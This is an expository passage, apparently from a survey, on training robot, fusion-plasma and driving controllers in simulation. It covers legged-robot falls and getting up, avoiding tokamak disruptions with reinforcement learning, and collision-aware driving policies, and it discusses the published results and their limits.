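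The method assumes that real conditions stay within the range the simulator covered, and the robot cannot yet detect when they leave it. The arm also started using each update after just ten runs, without a separate safety test. Dejavu could not certify these updates without more runs, because the arm learned from its own real runs and testing each new version would take hundreds or thousands of others.

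## Legged robots and falls

A walking robot can fall, and the fall may do more damage than whatever caused it. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that ended in 2015, robots fell in 26 of 46 trials, and people had to help after 25 of those falls (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*).

Practising falls in simulation helps only if the simulator models friction, motors and impacts accurately. Friction determines whether a foot slips. The motors determine whether the robot can swing a leg out in time to catch itself, because a motor near its limit delivers less force than the policy commands, and delivers it late. The force with which the body hits the ground determines what breaks.

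### Simulated motion and simulated force

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes movement. Contact is the hardest part to compute, because real objects deform slightly where they touch, and simulating this over such small distances and times takes a lot of computation. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three engines that approximate contact in different ways.

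Drake lets two objects overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a force

f = k · (1 + b · v) · δ,

where δ is the depth of the overlap, v is how fast it is growing, k is the stiffness of the contact and b sets how much energy the impact absorbs. MuJoCo also softens contact. It finds the forces by solving an optimization problem that always has exactly one solution, which makes it fast, but simulated objects can glide along without quite touching. Bullet treats objects as perfectly rigid. It adjusts the force at one contact at a time, over and over, and may stop before all the forces are consistent.

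Acosta and colleagues tuned the friction, stiffness and damping in three physics engines to match recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. On average, the simulated cube was off by 13.5% of its width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce. The simulated cube occasionally slid where the real one had bounced, and came to rest on a different face.

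The measured friction coefficient was 0.18, but the best-fitting value was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the engines may need different values to make up for effects they do not model. Tuning a simulator until its motion looks right may therefore give the wrong friction coefficient.

The physics engines Drake and MuJoCo also simulated 22 jump landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They closely matched the speed of its hips, knees and ankles during the 50 milliseconds around impact. They were less accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet. The simulated robot then twisted too sharply, probably because the engines treat each contact as a point, which cannot resist twisting as a real foot does.

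A simulator can reproduce the motion of a fall but get the impact force wrong. Suppose a robot's 2 kg head hits the floor at 3 metres per second. The average force is 3,000 newtons if the head stops in 2 milliseconds, and 300 newtons if it stops in 20. The two falls would look almost identical on video, but only the first might crack the camera. Acosta and colleagues compared three physics engines and found that MuJoCo's contacts lasted longer and had lower peak forces than those of the other two.

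Balance transfers to reality better than protection from impact, partly because it depends mainly on the motion of the whole body, which physics engines reproduce well. A balancing robot can also correct its mistakes. Many humanoid policies choose a new action 50 times a second, so if a real push-off is weaker than the simulated one, the robot can respond 20 milliseconds later. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the force peaks in a humanoid's fall can last less than a millisecond, so they can damage the robot before the policy chooses its next action.

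Randomization also helps less with impact. Acosta and colleagues observed that designers rarely randomize any contact property except friction. They also considered testing Isaac Gym, a simulator that researchers later used to train some humanoids to fall and get up. At the time, it did not let users adjust the softness of contacts, and its accuracy on their data was "quite poor".

Measuring the error on real machines is also difficult. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024), which studies robot arms that strike objects on purpose, notes that vibrations after an impact differ each time, so comparing speeds directly can be misleading. Its method instead measures how much correction the arm's controller applies to follow the motion the simulator predicted, since a better prediction requires less correction.

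Damage itself is usually missing from the simulation altogether. The simulated robots in these studies consist of rigid parts that never crack, so designers penalize stand-ins such as contact force and joint torque. (The limit on the Go1's joint angles was a stand-in of the same kind.)

### A learned model of ANYmal's motors

Motors can be as hard to simulate as contact. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, has 12 motorized joints, each with a built-in spring. A command passes through several layers of software, a motor, gears and the spring before the leg moves. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced this chain in simulation with a small neural network trained on real data.

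Researchers made a legged robot move its feet up and down at various speeds, pushed it around by hand, and recorded its 12 joints 400 times a second. This produced more than a million samples in less than four minutes. A neural network trained on these samples learned to use a joint's movement over the previous 20 milliseconds to predict the torque, or turning force, that the joint would produce. Its typical error on data from later walking tests was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model of an ideal motor that obeys every command instantly.

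Hwangbo and colleagues added the network to a simulator and used it to train a walking policy. With this policy, the real ANYmal walked for five minutes without a failure. When they instead trained policies with the idealized motor or with a conventional motor model that they had tuned by hand for more than a week, the real robot fell before completing a single step. Its limbs shook violently, which the researchers attribute to delays that the models did not capture properly.

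Researchers trained a separate policy to get ANYmal up after a fall. It worked on the first attempt on the physical robot, and loosening the limits on joint speed raised its success rate to 100%. ANYmal got up from all nine random positions tested, including one in which it lay almost upside down. Training used 79 days of simulated time, computed in eleven hours. Learning the same skill on the physical robot would have taken months.

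Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019) followed up with *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which combined getting up, standing and walking. They started ANYmal from 50 fallen positions and disturbed it 50 times while it stood or walked. It fell more than 100 times in all and failed to recover three times. If each fall was independent, the true failure rate could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

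Self-righting failed when a joint had turned a full revolution, a position that rarely occurred in training. Lee and colleagues note that this is very unlikely when ANYmal falls while walking, and that a small software change would fix it. A more serious limitation was that they trained and tested the policy only on flat ground.

Later work addressed falls on rougher ground. *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains* (2024) trains recovery on many shapes and types of terrain and applies the method to several models of robot. According to He and colleagues, an earlier quadruped could keep dribbling a ball across snow and rough ground because it had learned to recover from falls.

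### What training misses when it stops at the fall

ANYmal needed separate policies for walking and getting up, partly because each walking episode in training ended with a penalty as soon as the robot's body touched the ground. This training taught the robot to stay up but gave it no practice at getting up from positions such as lying on its side with a leg trapped underneath.

To teach self-righting, Lee and colleagues dropped the simulated robot from half a metre with its joints in random positions. Episodes ended only when time ran out. They also capped some penalties so the robot would not gain by ending an episode early.

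ANYmal normally estimated its height from the positions of its feet on the ground, but this estimate became badly wrong after a fall. Sometimes the robot switched to walking while still lying down, jumped up and hit itself. Lee and colleagues fixed this by training another network to estimate height from the robot's tilt and joint angles.

Falling softly is a separate skill from staying upright, and a policy trained only to stay upright can fall harder than a robot whose motors switch to damping, which merely resists movement. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in simulation on the Unitree G1 humanoid. Peak joint torque averaged 613 newton-metres when the walking policy stayed in control throughout the fall, and 304 with damping. Protected parts, such as the head and hands, hit something in 99% of falls under the walking policy, compared with 56% with damping.

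Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that their walking policy caused higher contact forces during falls than holding a fixed pose did. This is probably because the policy keeps making balance corrections after recovery has become impossible, which drives the robot's limbs hard into the ground.

### Falling with less damage

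SafeFall uses a small network to monitor a robot's tilt and joints. When the network predicts an unavoidable fall, a protective policy takes over from the walking policy. Meng and colleagues trained the network and the protective policy on simulated falls caused by pushes, slips, trips, delays and faulty sensor readings. The network wrongly predicted a fall in 0.06% of stable moments and gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average.

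The protective policy's training episodes lasted 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds at 50 steps a second. They covered the fall and the impact but not getting up. The short episodes made learning easier because the forces that matter appear only briefly. Training also penalized force more heavily on more fragile parts. A given force on the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as the same force on a shin, and 2,000 times as much as on the torso.

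In more than 5,000 simulated falls, SafeFall reduced peak contact force by 68% and peak joint torque by 78% relative to the walking policy, which is a weak baseline. Relative to damping, the reductions were 59% and 57%.

Meng and colleagues then pushed a real G1, tripped it while it ran at 3 metres per second, and made it step off a 30 cm platform. They used motion capture to measure impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts. The peak impulse over 100 milliseconds was 22% lower with SafeFall than with damping. In simulation, impulse had fallen by 18%, but that figure covered a single simulation step, so the two are only roughly comparable.

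A lower impulse does not necessarily mean a lower peak force, so the large reductions in force and torque have been shown only in simulation. Meng and colleagues do not report the number of real falls, and they say the system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. The robot would need to see where it is falling to handle stairs and ledges, which they note often cause the worst damage.

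SafeFall also treats carrying on and falling as the robot's only options. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) adds the option of abandoning a risky move and landing upright. Under moderately varied simulated physics, aborting returned the robot to a standing position 89% of the time. At the same false-alarm rate, the method detected more falls than predictors like SafeFall's and gave warning 30–60% earlier. The researchers also tested it in 13 side flips by a real humanoid, the LimX Oli. They acknowledge that this is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since even 13 trials without a false alarm would be compatible with a rate of up to 21%.

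In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) at Disney Research trained a two-legged robot to fall gently into a pose chosen by an artist. They pushed the real robot over with a stick, testing ten target poses, and saw no noticeable damage. This is encouraging, but the robot is small (16 kg and 84 cm tall) and relied partly on motion capture to track its own movement, which would not be available outside a laboratory.

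Their training shows how difficult it is to penalize impacts accurately. The physics engine sometimes produced absurdly large contact forces, so they capped forces at 10,000 newtons during training. This kept learning stable, but a realistic impact above the cap would have drawn no larger penalty than one at the cap. Such impacts are possible. When Wang and colleagues dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre to test protective padding, the peak force without padding was 86,800 newtons.

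Shi's group had a different problem with the G1. When they rewarded the simulated robot for bracing itself with its arms, it learned to thrust them straight against the ground, which would probably break real joints. The simulated joints could not break, so stiff arms had no drawback, much as sliding along walls had none for Habitat's robots. The researchers instead penalized contact forces all over the body, excessive torque and joints slamming into their limits. The robot then learned to form a triangle with its bent arm, which spreads the load, and they transferred this policy to a real G1.

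Wang and colleagues studied falls with the PM01, a 42 kg humanoid. Without padding, it typically suffered a serious failure within its first three falls, such as a cracked housing, a damaged circuit board or a jammed motor. They then covered its vulnerable areas with a material that stays soft in normal use but stiffens on impact. The padded robot fell more than 30 times in a row without visible damage. It also survived tumbling down stairs and being dropped from a second-storey platform, although its cameras and laser scanners were still unprotected.

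Simulation helped researchers decide where to put the padding. They simulated 1,300 falls after pushes, power cuts, trips and slips, and mapped where the body hit the ground. The impacts clustered on the sides of the body and around protruding joints, which matched the damage on robots scrapped after long testing. To choose the padding's thickness, they also needed to know the impact forces, so they calibrated their model of the material against real drop tests. A 12 mm layer cut the peak force in those tests by 87%.

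This division of labour fits the results from the cube and Cassie. An ordinary simulator can predict where a robot lands, because that depends mostly on the motion of its whole body. The force of the impact depends on details of the contact, which may have to be measured in the real world. Padding also makes errors in the simulated force less dangerous by leaving a wider margin before something breaks.

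### Getting up again

A humanoid's hips, elbows, hands and back may all touch the ground as it gets up, so the shape of its whole body matters. He and colleagues demonstrated this with HumanUP, which they trained in simulation and tested on a real G1. To run faster, many simulators replace a robot's detailed surface with simpler shapes. A policy trained entirely on simplified shapes succeeded in 94% of simulated attempts, even when tested with the detailed surface, but failed all five attempts on flat ground with the real robot. The researchers believe the real robot's body touched the ground in different places than it had in simulation.

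HumanUP uses two stages of training to teach a robot to stand up after a fall. In the first, the simulation simplifies the robot's shape and puts few limits on its motors, so that the robot can discover any way of standing up. The resulting motion takes less than a second and would be unsafe on a real robot. The second stage slows the motion to eight seconds and trains a new policy to follow it, using the robot's detailed shape, varied ground, random starting positions and strong penalties for jerky or forceful movement.

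These penalties were essential. An earlier method, designed for animated characters, got the simulated robot up from its back in 93% of attempts. But the robot kept jumping after it had stood up, and its movements were so abrupt that He and colleagues considered them unsafe to try on the real robot.

HumanUP got the robot up from its back in 95% of simulated attempts and 78.3% of real ones. The real tests took place on concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow, so the difference partly reflects difficult ground as well as simulator errors. The manufacturer's controller, which replays a fixed motion, succeeded in 41.7% of real attempts. Rolling over from the front was easier, and HumanUP did so in 98.3% of real attempts. All three real-world percentages are consistent with 60 trials each, or ten per surface. Most of the failures He and colleagues describe involved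 slipping in the snow or placing a foot badly on the slope.

The skill is also limited to the kinds of places the robot practised in. *ROOF* (2026) tested HumanUP and another getting-up method, HoST, beneath overhead plates, as if the robot had fallen under a table. Both had succeeded in nearly all trials on open, flat ground, but they did worse under the plates, which their training had not included. A policy trained with overhead obstacles had the highest success rate. The problem was the range of situations in training rather than the accuracy of the simulated physics, since a robot that always has clear space above it does not learn to make room before standing.

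Getting up after a planned test is also easier than getting up after an accident. In *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (2026), a real humanoid botched a jump down from a ledge and, another time, tipped over after a terrain-sensing error. Both times it got up and continued walking, using movements that were not in its human motion training data. These examples show a single policy handling both walking and recovery, but they don't establish a success rate.

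### Humanoids in public races

Public races offer a rough record of how well humanoid robots stay upright outside the laboratory. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* that 21 humanoids started a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025 and only six finished. Human operators guided the robots throughout, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) in the state-run magazine China Today. All the finishers took more than two and a half hours.

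A year later, more than 100 teams took part. The winner, built by the phone maker Honor, navigated autonomously and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. China Today calls the robot Flash, while Global Times (2026) calls it Lightning. Honor's robots also came second and third.

The large improvement is not a measure of sim-to-real transfer, because the teams changed their hardware as well as their training. The winning time also gives no information about how often the other robots fell. Finishing is an imperfect measure of balance too, since a robot can fall and still finish, or drop out because of a flat battery.

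Developers still plan for falls. One of the Tiangong robots won a 400-metre obstacle race at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Guo Yijie, who leads their development, said that falling was normal in competition and that the robots were trained to get up quickly (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*).

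## Fusion plasmas and disruptions

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for fusion power research. Its magnets hold a plasma away from the walls. The plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from the atoms. It can be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius and carries a strong electric current. In each run, or discharge, operators raise the current, hold it steady and then ramp it down.

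A disruption is a sudden loss of the confined plasma. It can happen when the plasma gets too close to a stability limit or when dust falls into it, and confinement can fail in less than a millisecond, according to *Fewer runaways than expected in ITER disruptions* (2025), from the French fusion research institute IRFM. The escaping heat can melt parts of the machine, and the forces can shorten its life, as ITER's *Disruption mitigation* explains. Some disruptions also produce a beam of very fast "runaway" electrons that can damage the inner wall.

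Disruptions are generally not a serious problem in small experimental tokamaks, according to Chu (2025) in *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants*. But in ITER, the very large international tokamak now under construction, a few disruptions could cause irreversible damage, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*. Researchers can therefore learn from real failures on small machines, as they did with the 27-gram drone, but not on ITER, where avoidance matters most.

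Disruptions are also much harder to simulate than falls. Even calculating whether a plasma is about to become unstable can require computations that are far too slow to use during a discharge. Physicists are still developing models of the heat and forces that a disruption produces. In 2025, IRFM found that an effect missing from earlier simulations reduces the number of runaway electrons.

For the controllers in this section, designers therefore replaced the disruption with warning signs, such as limits on measurable quantities or the estimated probability of an instability.

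### Keeping the plasma where the simulator is accurate

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies for TCV, a Swiss research tokamak with a chamber 1.5 metres high. Each policy receives about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 magnet coils, 10,000 times a second.

Degrave and colleagues' simulator computes the currents in the coils and the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure. It uses a few adjustable numbers instead of computing how heat and current spread through the plasma. They randomized three of these numbers within ranges taken from real experiments: the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure, and how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. The values stayed fixed during each run and the policy could not observe them, so it had to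 work with any combination.

Varying these numbers does not help where the equations are wrong, and the researchers knew that the simulator represented some conditions badly. They used a method they call learned-region avoidance, which ended the run with a large negative reward if the simulated plasma entered any of these conditions. They used the same rule to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

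This use of a catastrophe penalty is unusual because the forbidden region is not necessarily dangerous. The designers penalize it because they cannot predict how the real plasma would behave there. A policy that avoids the region in simulation should also keep the real plasma in conditions that the simulation modeled accurately.

Degrave and colleagues used the same technique to avoid a hardware fault. TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero output if the current in a coil changes direction while the controller is requesting too little voltage. The simulated power supplies had a delay and an offset but no such fault. The team penalized coil currents near zero instead of modelling the fault. The policy learned to raise the voltage when a current changed direction, which kept the power supplies from getting stuck on the real machine.

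All the policies ran on TCV without further training. In a basic test, one policy raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes (kA), made the plasma taller, moved it by 10 cm and prepared it for shutdown. The typical error was 0.75 cm in shape, against a target of 2 cm, and 0.62 kA in current, against a target of 5 kA.

A harder test used a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide. Tall plasmas hold their heat better, but a small vertical displacement grows exponentially unless the magnets correct it. In this plasma, a displacement would have grown 2.7-fold in about 0.7 milliseconds, and the policy could act only seven times in that period. The policy kept the plasma stable. Another policy maintained two separate plasmas in the chamber for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

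When the researchers rewarded a policy only for holding the plasma's position and current, it produced a rounder plasma. This shape removed the vertical instability that the policy would otherwise have had to keep correcting.

These tests are strong evidence that precise magnetic control can transfer from simulation, even for an unstable plasma. The evidence about disruptions is weaker, because Degrave and colleagues describe individual demonstrations and give no disruption rate. They write that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions", and recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic cut-off for machines that cannot tolerate a disruption.

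Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) found larger errors when real conditions differed from those in training. They trained magnetic controllers for DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. In their first simulations, the plasma started at a random temperature and cooled, because the simulator left out external heating. On DIII-D, one controller kept a strongly heated plasma centred but let its outer edge move much closer to the wall. Another strayed from its target under 7.5 megawatts of continuous heating and recovered once the heating stopped.

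The researchers then held the simulated temperatures and densities constant within each run, at values up to four times those measured. The new controllers kept the plasma's centre within 1 cm of its target and its shape within 1.5 cm, and changes in heating did not visibly disturb its position. The two sets of controllers trained on different reference discharges, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that including a condition in training works better than relying on the policy to handle it untrained.

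### Learning from past instabilities

Seo and colleagues wanted to avoid tearing instability, the leading cause of disruptions. During this instability, the magnetic field inside the plasma breaks and reconnects, forming "magnetic islands" that let energy escape. Lower pressure often prevents the instability but can trigger it in some conditions, so a controller cannot simply lower the pressure whenever it detects danger.

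They trained a neural network on past DIII-D discharges, using magnetic sensor readings to label when the plasma had been tearing. The network takes measurements of the plasma and the planned control settings, and predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds ahead and the likelihood of tearing, or "tearability", on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used it as the simulator for RL, so the new policy could learn from instabilities that had already happened, without anyone having to derive them from physics or cause new ones.

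In each training step, the policy received measurements from a randomly chosen moment in the past discharges and selected a heating power and plasma shape. Its reward was

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where β is the predicted pressure (scaled to allow for the magnetic field, current and size of the plasma), T is the predicted tearability and k is a threshold. With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2, the policy earns 2 points at a tearability of 0.49 but loses 0.01 at 0.51. Even certain tearing costs only 0.5. Most of the deterrent is the loss of the reward for pressure, much as the corridor drone's only deterrent was the reward it would miss after a crash.

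Seo and colleagues tested the policy on DIII-D under conditions similar to those planned for ITER, in which tearing is especially likely. The table shows the six discharges they discuss individually.

| Control method | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional, pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
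| Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned, with added radio-frequency heating | Control of the plasma current failed at 3.1 seconds; disruption later |

The policy with the most cautious threshold, 0.2, failed. It kept the estimated tearability below 0.2 for the first 5 seconds, mostly by holding the heating power down. When the danger rose, the predictor gave 300 milliseconds of warning, but the heating was already at the minimum DIII-D's control system allowed. Operators had set this minimum to keep the plasma from dropping into a state that holds heat less well. Training did not include the minimum, so the policy had learned to rely on a reduction in power that the real machine would not allow.

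The simulator included the hazard and the warning came in time, but the simulated machine could do something the real one could not. Legged robots have a similar problem when a motor delivers less force than the policy commands. The fusion problem looks simple to fix, since designers could add the minimum to the simulator and retrain.

In the last discharge in the table, the loss of current control was an accident unrelated to the policy. Tearability briefly rose above the threshold, and the policy brought it back down. The plasma disrupted later because its current was too low, a problem the policy had no means of correcting.

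Seo and colleagues also compare discharges from before and after they introduced the policy. All but the low-pressure discharge disrupted before the change, and only two did afterwards. However, the "before" group includes discharges in which tearing began before the policy had taken over, which makes the policy look better. The researchers argue that each discharge provides more evidence than a conventional experiment because it contains many control decisions. This is reasonable for judging how the policy responds to changes, but each discharge still provides only one result on whether the plasma disrupts.

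Some of the other evidence depends on the predictor being right. In a test on 1,000 moments from past discharges, the policy reduced estimated tearability in 98.6% of the unstable ones, but the estimates came from the same network used to train the policy. A policy could score well by exploiting the network's mistakes. The two discharges that stayed stable to the end are better evidence because their outcome did not depend on the network's estimates.

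### Repairing the simulator after a disruption

Ramping a plasma down to end a discharge safely can itself cause a disruption. In a recent high-performance campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, most disruptions happened during rampdown. Raising the current by about 15% increased the share of discharges ending in disruption from about 20% to 50%. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* as a reason to design rampdowns more carefully.

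Part of the danger comes from density. Physicists compare a plasma's density with an approximate limit using the Greenwald fraction,

f = nπa² / I,

where n is the average density (in units of 10²⁰ electrons per cubic metre), a is half the plasma's width in metres and I is its current in millions of amperes. The risk of disruption rises as f approaches 1. If the current halves before the density has had time to fall, f doubles, so a plasma at 0.6 would reach 1.2. Shrinking the plasma lowers f, but it also changes the gap between the plasma and the wall.

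Existing simulators were poor at predicting rampdowns, so Wang and colleagues built one that combines simple physics with neural networks. For example, the plasma's stored energy W changes at the rate

dW/dt = heating − radiation − W/τ,

where τ measures how long the plasma holds its heat. The simulator calculates τ from a formula fitted to past discharges, and a neural network can adjust the result by at most 25% in either direction. Building in this much physics reduced the amount of data needed. The training set had 311 discharges, of which only five were in the relevant high-performance regime, and the rampdowns in those five were incomplete.

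The simulator could compute about 10,000 rampdowns a second on one graphics processor. The researchers used RL to find a schedule for the plasma's current, heating and shape, and programmed it into TCV. Unlike the policies of Degrave's and Seo's groups, the schedule did not respond to the plasma during the discharge, although TCV's ordinary controllers still worked to follow it.

The reward subtracted points for time, remaining current and remaining energy, and many more for exceeding a safety limit. According to Wang and colleagues' preprint, the penalty in the last four discharges was 1,000 points for exceeding a "soft" limit, such as a Greenwald fraction of 0.8, and 50,000 for exceeding a "hard" limit, such as a fraction of 1. These penalties applied only if more than 5% of the simulated rampdowns exceeded the limit, because protecting against every case would have made the schedule too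 slow.

The plasma had disrupted twice during TCV's original rampdown for this regime, with about 80 kA of current remaining. The goal was to reduce the current to 40 kA. The first optimized schedule reached the goal before the plasma disrupted, but an old software fault had put the plasma in the wrong position. The researchers spent the next two discharges tracing the fault.

The next discharge, with the fault fixed, also disrupted. The plasma moved vertically out of control, although the simulator had predicted that its vertical instability would be manageable. The prediction assumed the plasma would follow the planned shape exactly. The actual gap between the plasma and the inner wall was slightly off, which made the instability grow about ten times faster.

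Wang and colleagues added random errors in the gap to the training simulations and optimized the schedule again. The new schedule shrank the plasma less, which probably helped by keeping it closer to the stabilizing metal of the outer wall. In a later discharge, the gap was off by a similar amount, but the instability did not speed up.

The schedule that failed would have been the more stable of the two if there had been no error in the gap, so it would have done better in a simulator with perfect positioning. The useful change was to make the simulated control less accurate, which required no new plasma physics.

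All five discharges after the repair reached low current and energy. In the first, a software fault made the current spike at the end, but the researchers counted the rampdown as finished before the spike. The last two started at 170 kA instead of 140 kA, in a high-performance regime for which TCV had no rampdown data. In one of these, some of the heating failed and a tearing instability was already present. The simulator covered neither problem, and Wang and colleagues consider it fortunate that the plasma did not disrupt.

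They compared their nine discharges with five earlier ones. The plasma in the nine had significantly less energy left at the end, whether or not they counted the two discharges spent on the software fault (p = 0.002 in both cases, rounded down). The reduction in remaining current was significant only without those two (p = 0.024, against 0.12 with them). The researchers urge caution because the samples are small and a tokamak's behaviour changes over time, for instance with the condition of its walls.

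The five successes in a row did not all test the same schedule, because the researchers retrained the simulator and changed the schedule after the first. Even if they had, five successes would be compatible with a disruption rate of up to 45%. The evidence that the repair worked is stronger than the evidence for a low disruption rate, because the researchers identified the cause of the failure, changed the training to address it, and then saw a similar error do no harm.

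RL may not have been essential to this success. The schedules were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones.

### A controller that lost accuracy as the current fell

Vertical instability is a particular problem at EXL-50U, a tokamak that the Chinese company ENN operates. Of 251 recent discharges, 95 disrupted (38%), and loss of vertical control caused 77% of these disruptions. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy to hold the plasma at the right height. Its reward at each step was

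r = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|,

where Zₜ is the plasma's height above or below the middle of the chamber at step t. The run ended if the plasma strayed by 5 cm.

There is no separate penalty for catastrophe. Without discounting, the rewards over a run add up to the plasma's starting distance from the middle minus its final distance, in centimetres. A plasma that starts 1 cm away scores 1 if it returns to the middle and −4 if it drifts to the 5 cm limit. This modest difference can be enough to teach the policy to avoid the limit because the policy has no competing goal. Seo's policy, by contrast, earned more by raising the pressure, which could also bring the plasma closer to tearing.

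Xing and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator reconstructed from a single real discharge. The policy then controlled part of each of more than ten real discharges, and the plasma remained stable during those periods. In seven of these discharges, they compared the policy with the standard controller over neighbouring 100-millisecond periods. Both typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of the target on average, and the policy used less voltage in all seven.

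In one discharge, Xing and colleagues left the policy in control while the plasma current ramped down. The plasma drifted away from the middle and its oscillations grew. They attribute this to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used in training, and suggest updating the model during or between discharges.

The seven-discharge comparison stopped before the rampdown, when most of JET's disruptions occurred, so it supports the policy only for short periods of fairly steady current. Xing and colleagues do not report whether the policy would reduce the 38% disruption rate that motivated their work.

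### Avoiding unmodelled conditions or modelling them

Learned-region avoidance requires no examples of failure. Designers only need to know where their simulator is unreliable, so they can use the method on a machine that has never disrupted. The method can also handle faults that would be awkward to model, such as TCV's stuck power supplies.

But a plasma cannot always stay in well-modelled conditions. Every discharge has to end, and existing simulators are poor at predicting rampdowns. A failed heating beam or a speck of dust can also push the plasma into a region the designers meant it to avoid. A policy whose training runs always stopped at the edge of that region has had no training in getting back, just as a walking robot whose training runs always stopped when it fell has had no training in getting up.

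Designers also have to know that a region is unreliable before they can exclude it. Wang and colleagues learned only after a real disruption how much gap errors mattered. SPiDR's penalty for disagreement among simulators would not have helped detect the problem if all the simulators had assumed perfect positioning.

Avoidance can also reduce a reactor's energy output. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability* reports stable operation at low pressure under conventional control, but a power plant needs high pressure. For this reason, *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) objects to cutting beam power and instead looks for ways to prevent tearing by heating the plasma near where the instability forms. A model of the hazard lets designers look for such alternatives and operate closer to the limit.

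Such a model needs data from real failures, or at least from conditions close to them. DIII-D and TCV can supply these data, but ITER cannot risk enough disruptions to build a similar record. Seo and colleagues also note that ITER will have different sensors and controls, so engineers could not use the DIII-D policy there unchanged.

Wang and colleagues propose that operators of new machines start at low performance, where a disruption does less damage, and retrain the simulator after each small increase. Their two successful discharges at 170 kA are encouraging but too few to show that a current increase of this size is safe. At JET, a smaller relative increase more than doubled the disruption rate.

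Boozer (2021) doubts that steering can reliably protect ITER, because shutting down its plasma takes a long time compared with how far ahead operators can foresee danger. He compares this situation to driving fast through dense fog on an icy road. The DIII-D predictor gave 200 to 300 milliseconds of warning, which was enough to adjust the heating on that machine but may be too short for a controlled shutdown on ITER. ITER's planned disruption mitigation system would limit the damage if avoidance fails.

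## Driving policies trained on simulated collisions

Fusion researchers could train a controller on recorded instabilities because their machines had produced plenty of them. Developers of driverless cars have far more recordings, but very few show a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy on 100,000 miles (about 161,000 km) of San Francisco driving, which would include about 0.2 crashes at that rate. San Francisco's rate may be as high as one crash per 24,800 km, which would still give only six or seven.

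Many driving systems learn by imitating what human drivers did in the same situation. Each recording shows the result of only one choice, as Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) points out, and few recordings show a recovery from a dangerous position. If a policy drifts further out of its lane than the recorded drivers did, it has no example of how to get back, and its errors can build up.

Cars in uneventful recordings mostly keep their speed, so a policy can imitate them well by predicting that its own speed will stay the same. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains that such a policy brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

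Adding a collision penalty to replayed recordings solves only part of the problem, because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. If the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the policy's car, so the policy learns that braking early is dangerous. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video.

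In closed-loop simulation, the surroundings react to what the policy does. (Some benchmarks also use the term for tests in which the policy steers its own car among replayed traffic.) A simple way to make traffic react is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each car's acceleration to

a · (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²),

where a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap its driver wants. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes when the gap gets too small. The formula leaves out distraction and misjudgement, which cause many real crashes.

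The choice of traffic model can change the results considerably. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from real recordings, the same human driving paths scored 93.5 out of 100 among replayed traffic but 80.3 among traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

### Learning among copies of itself

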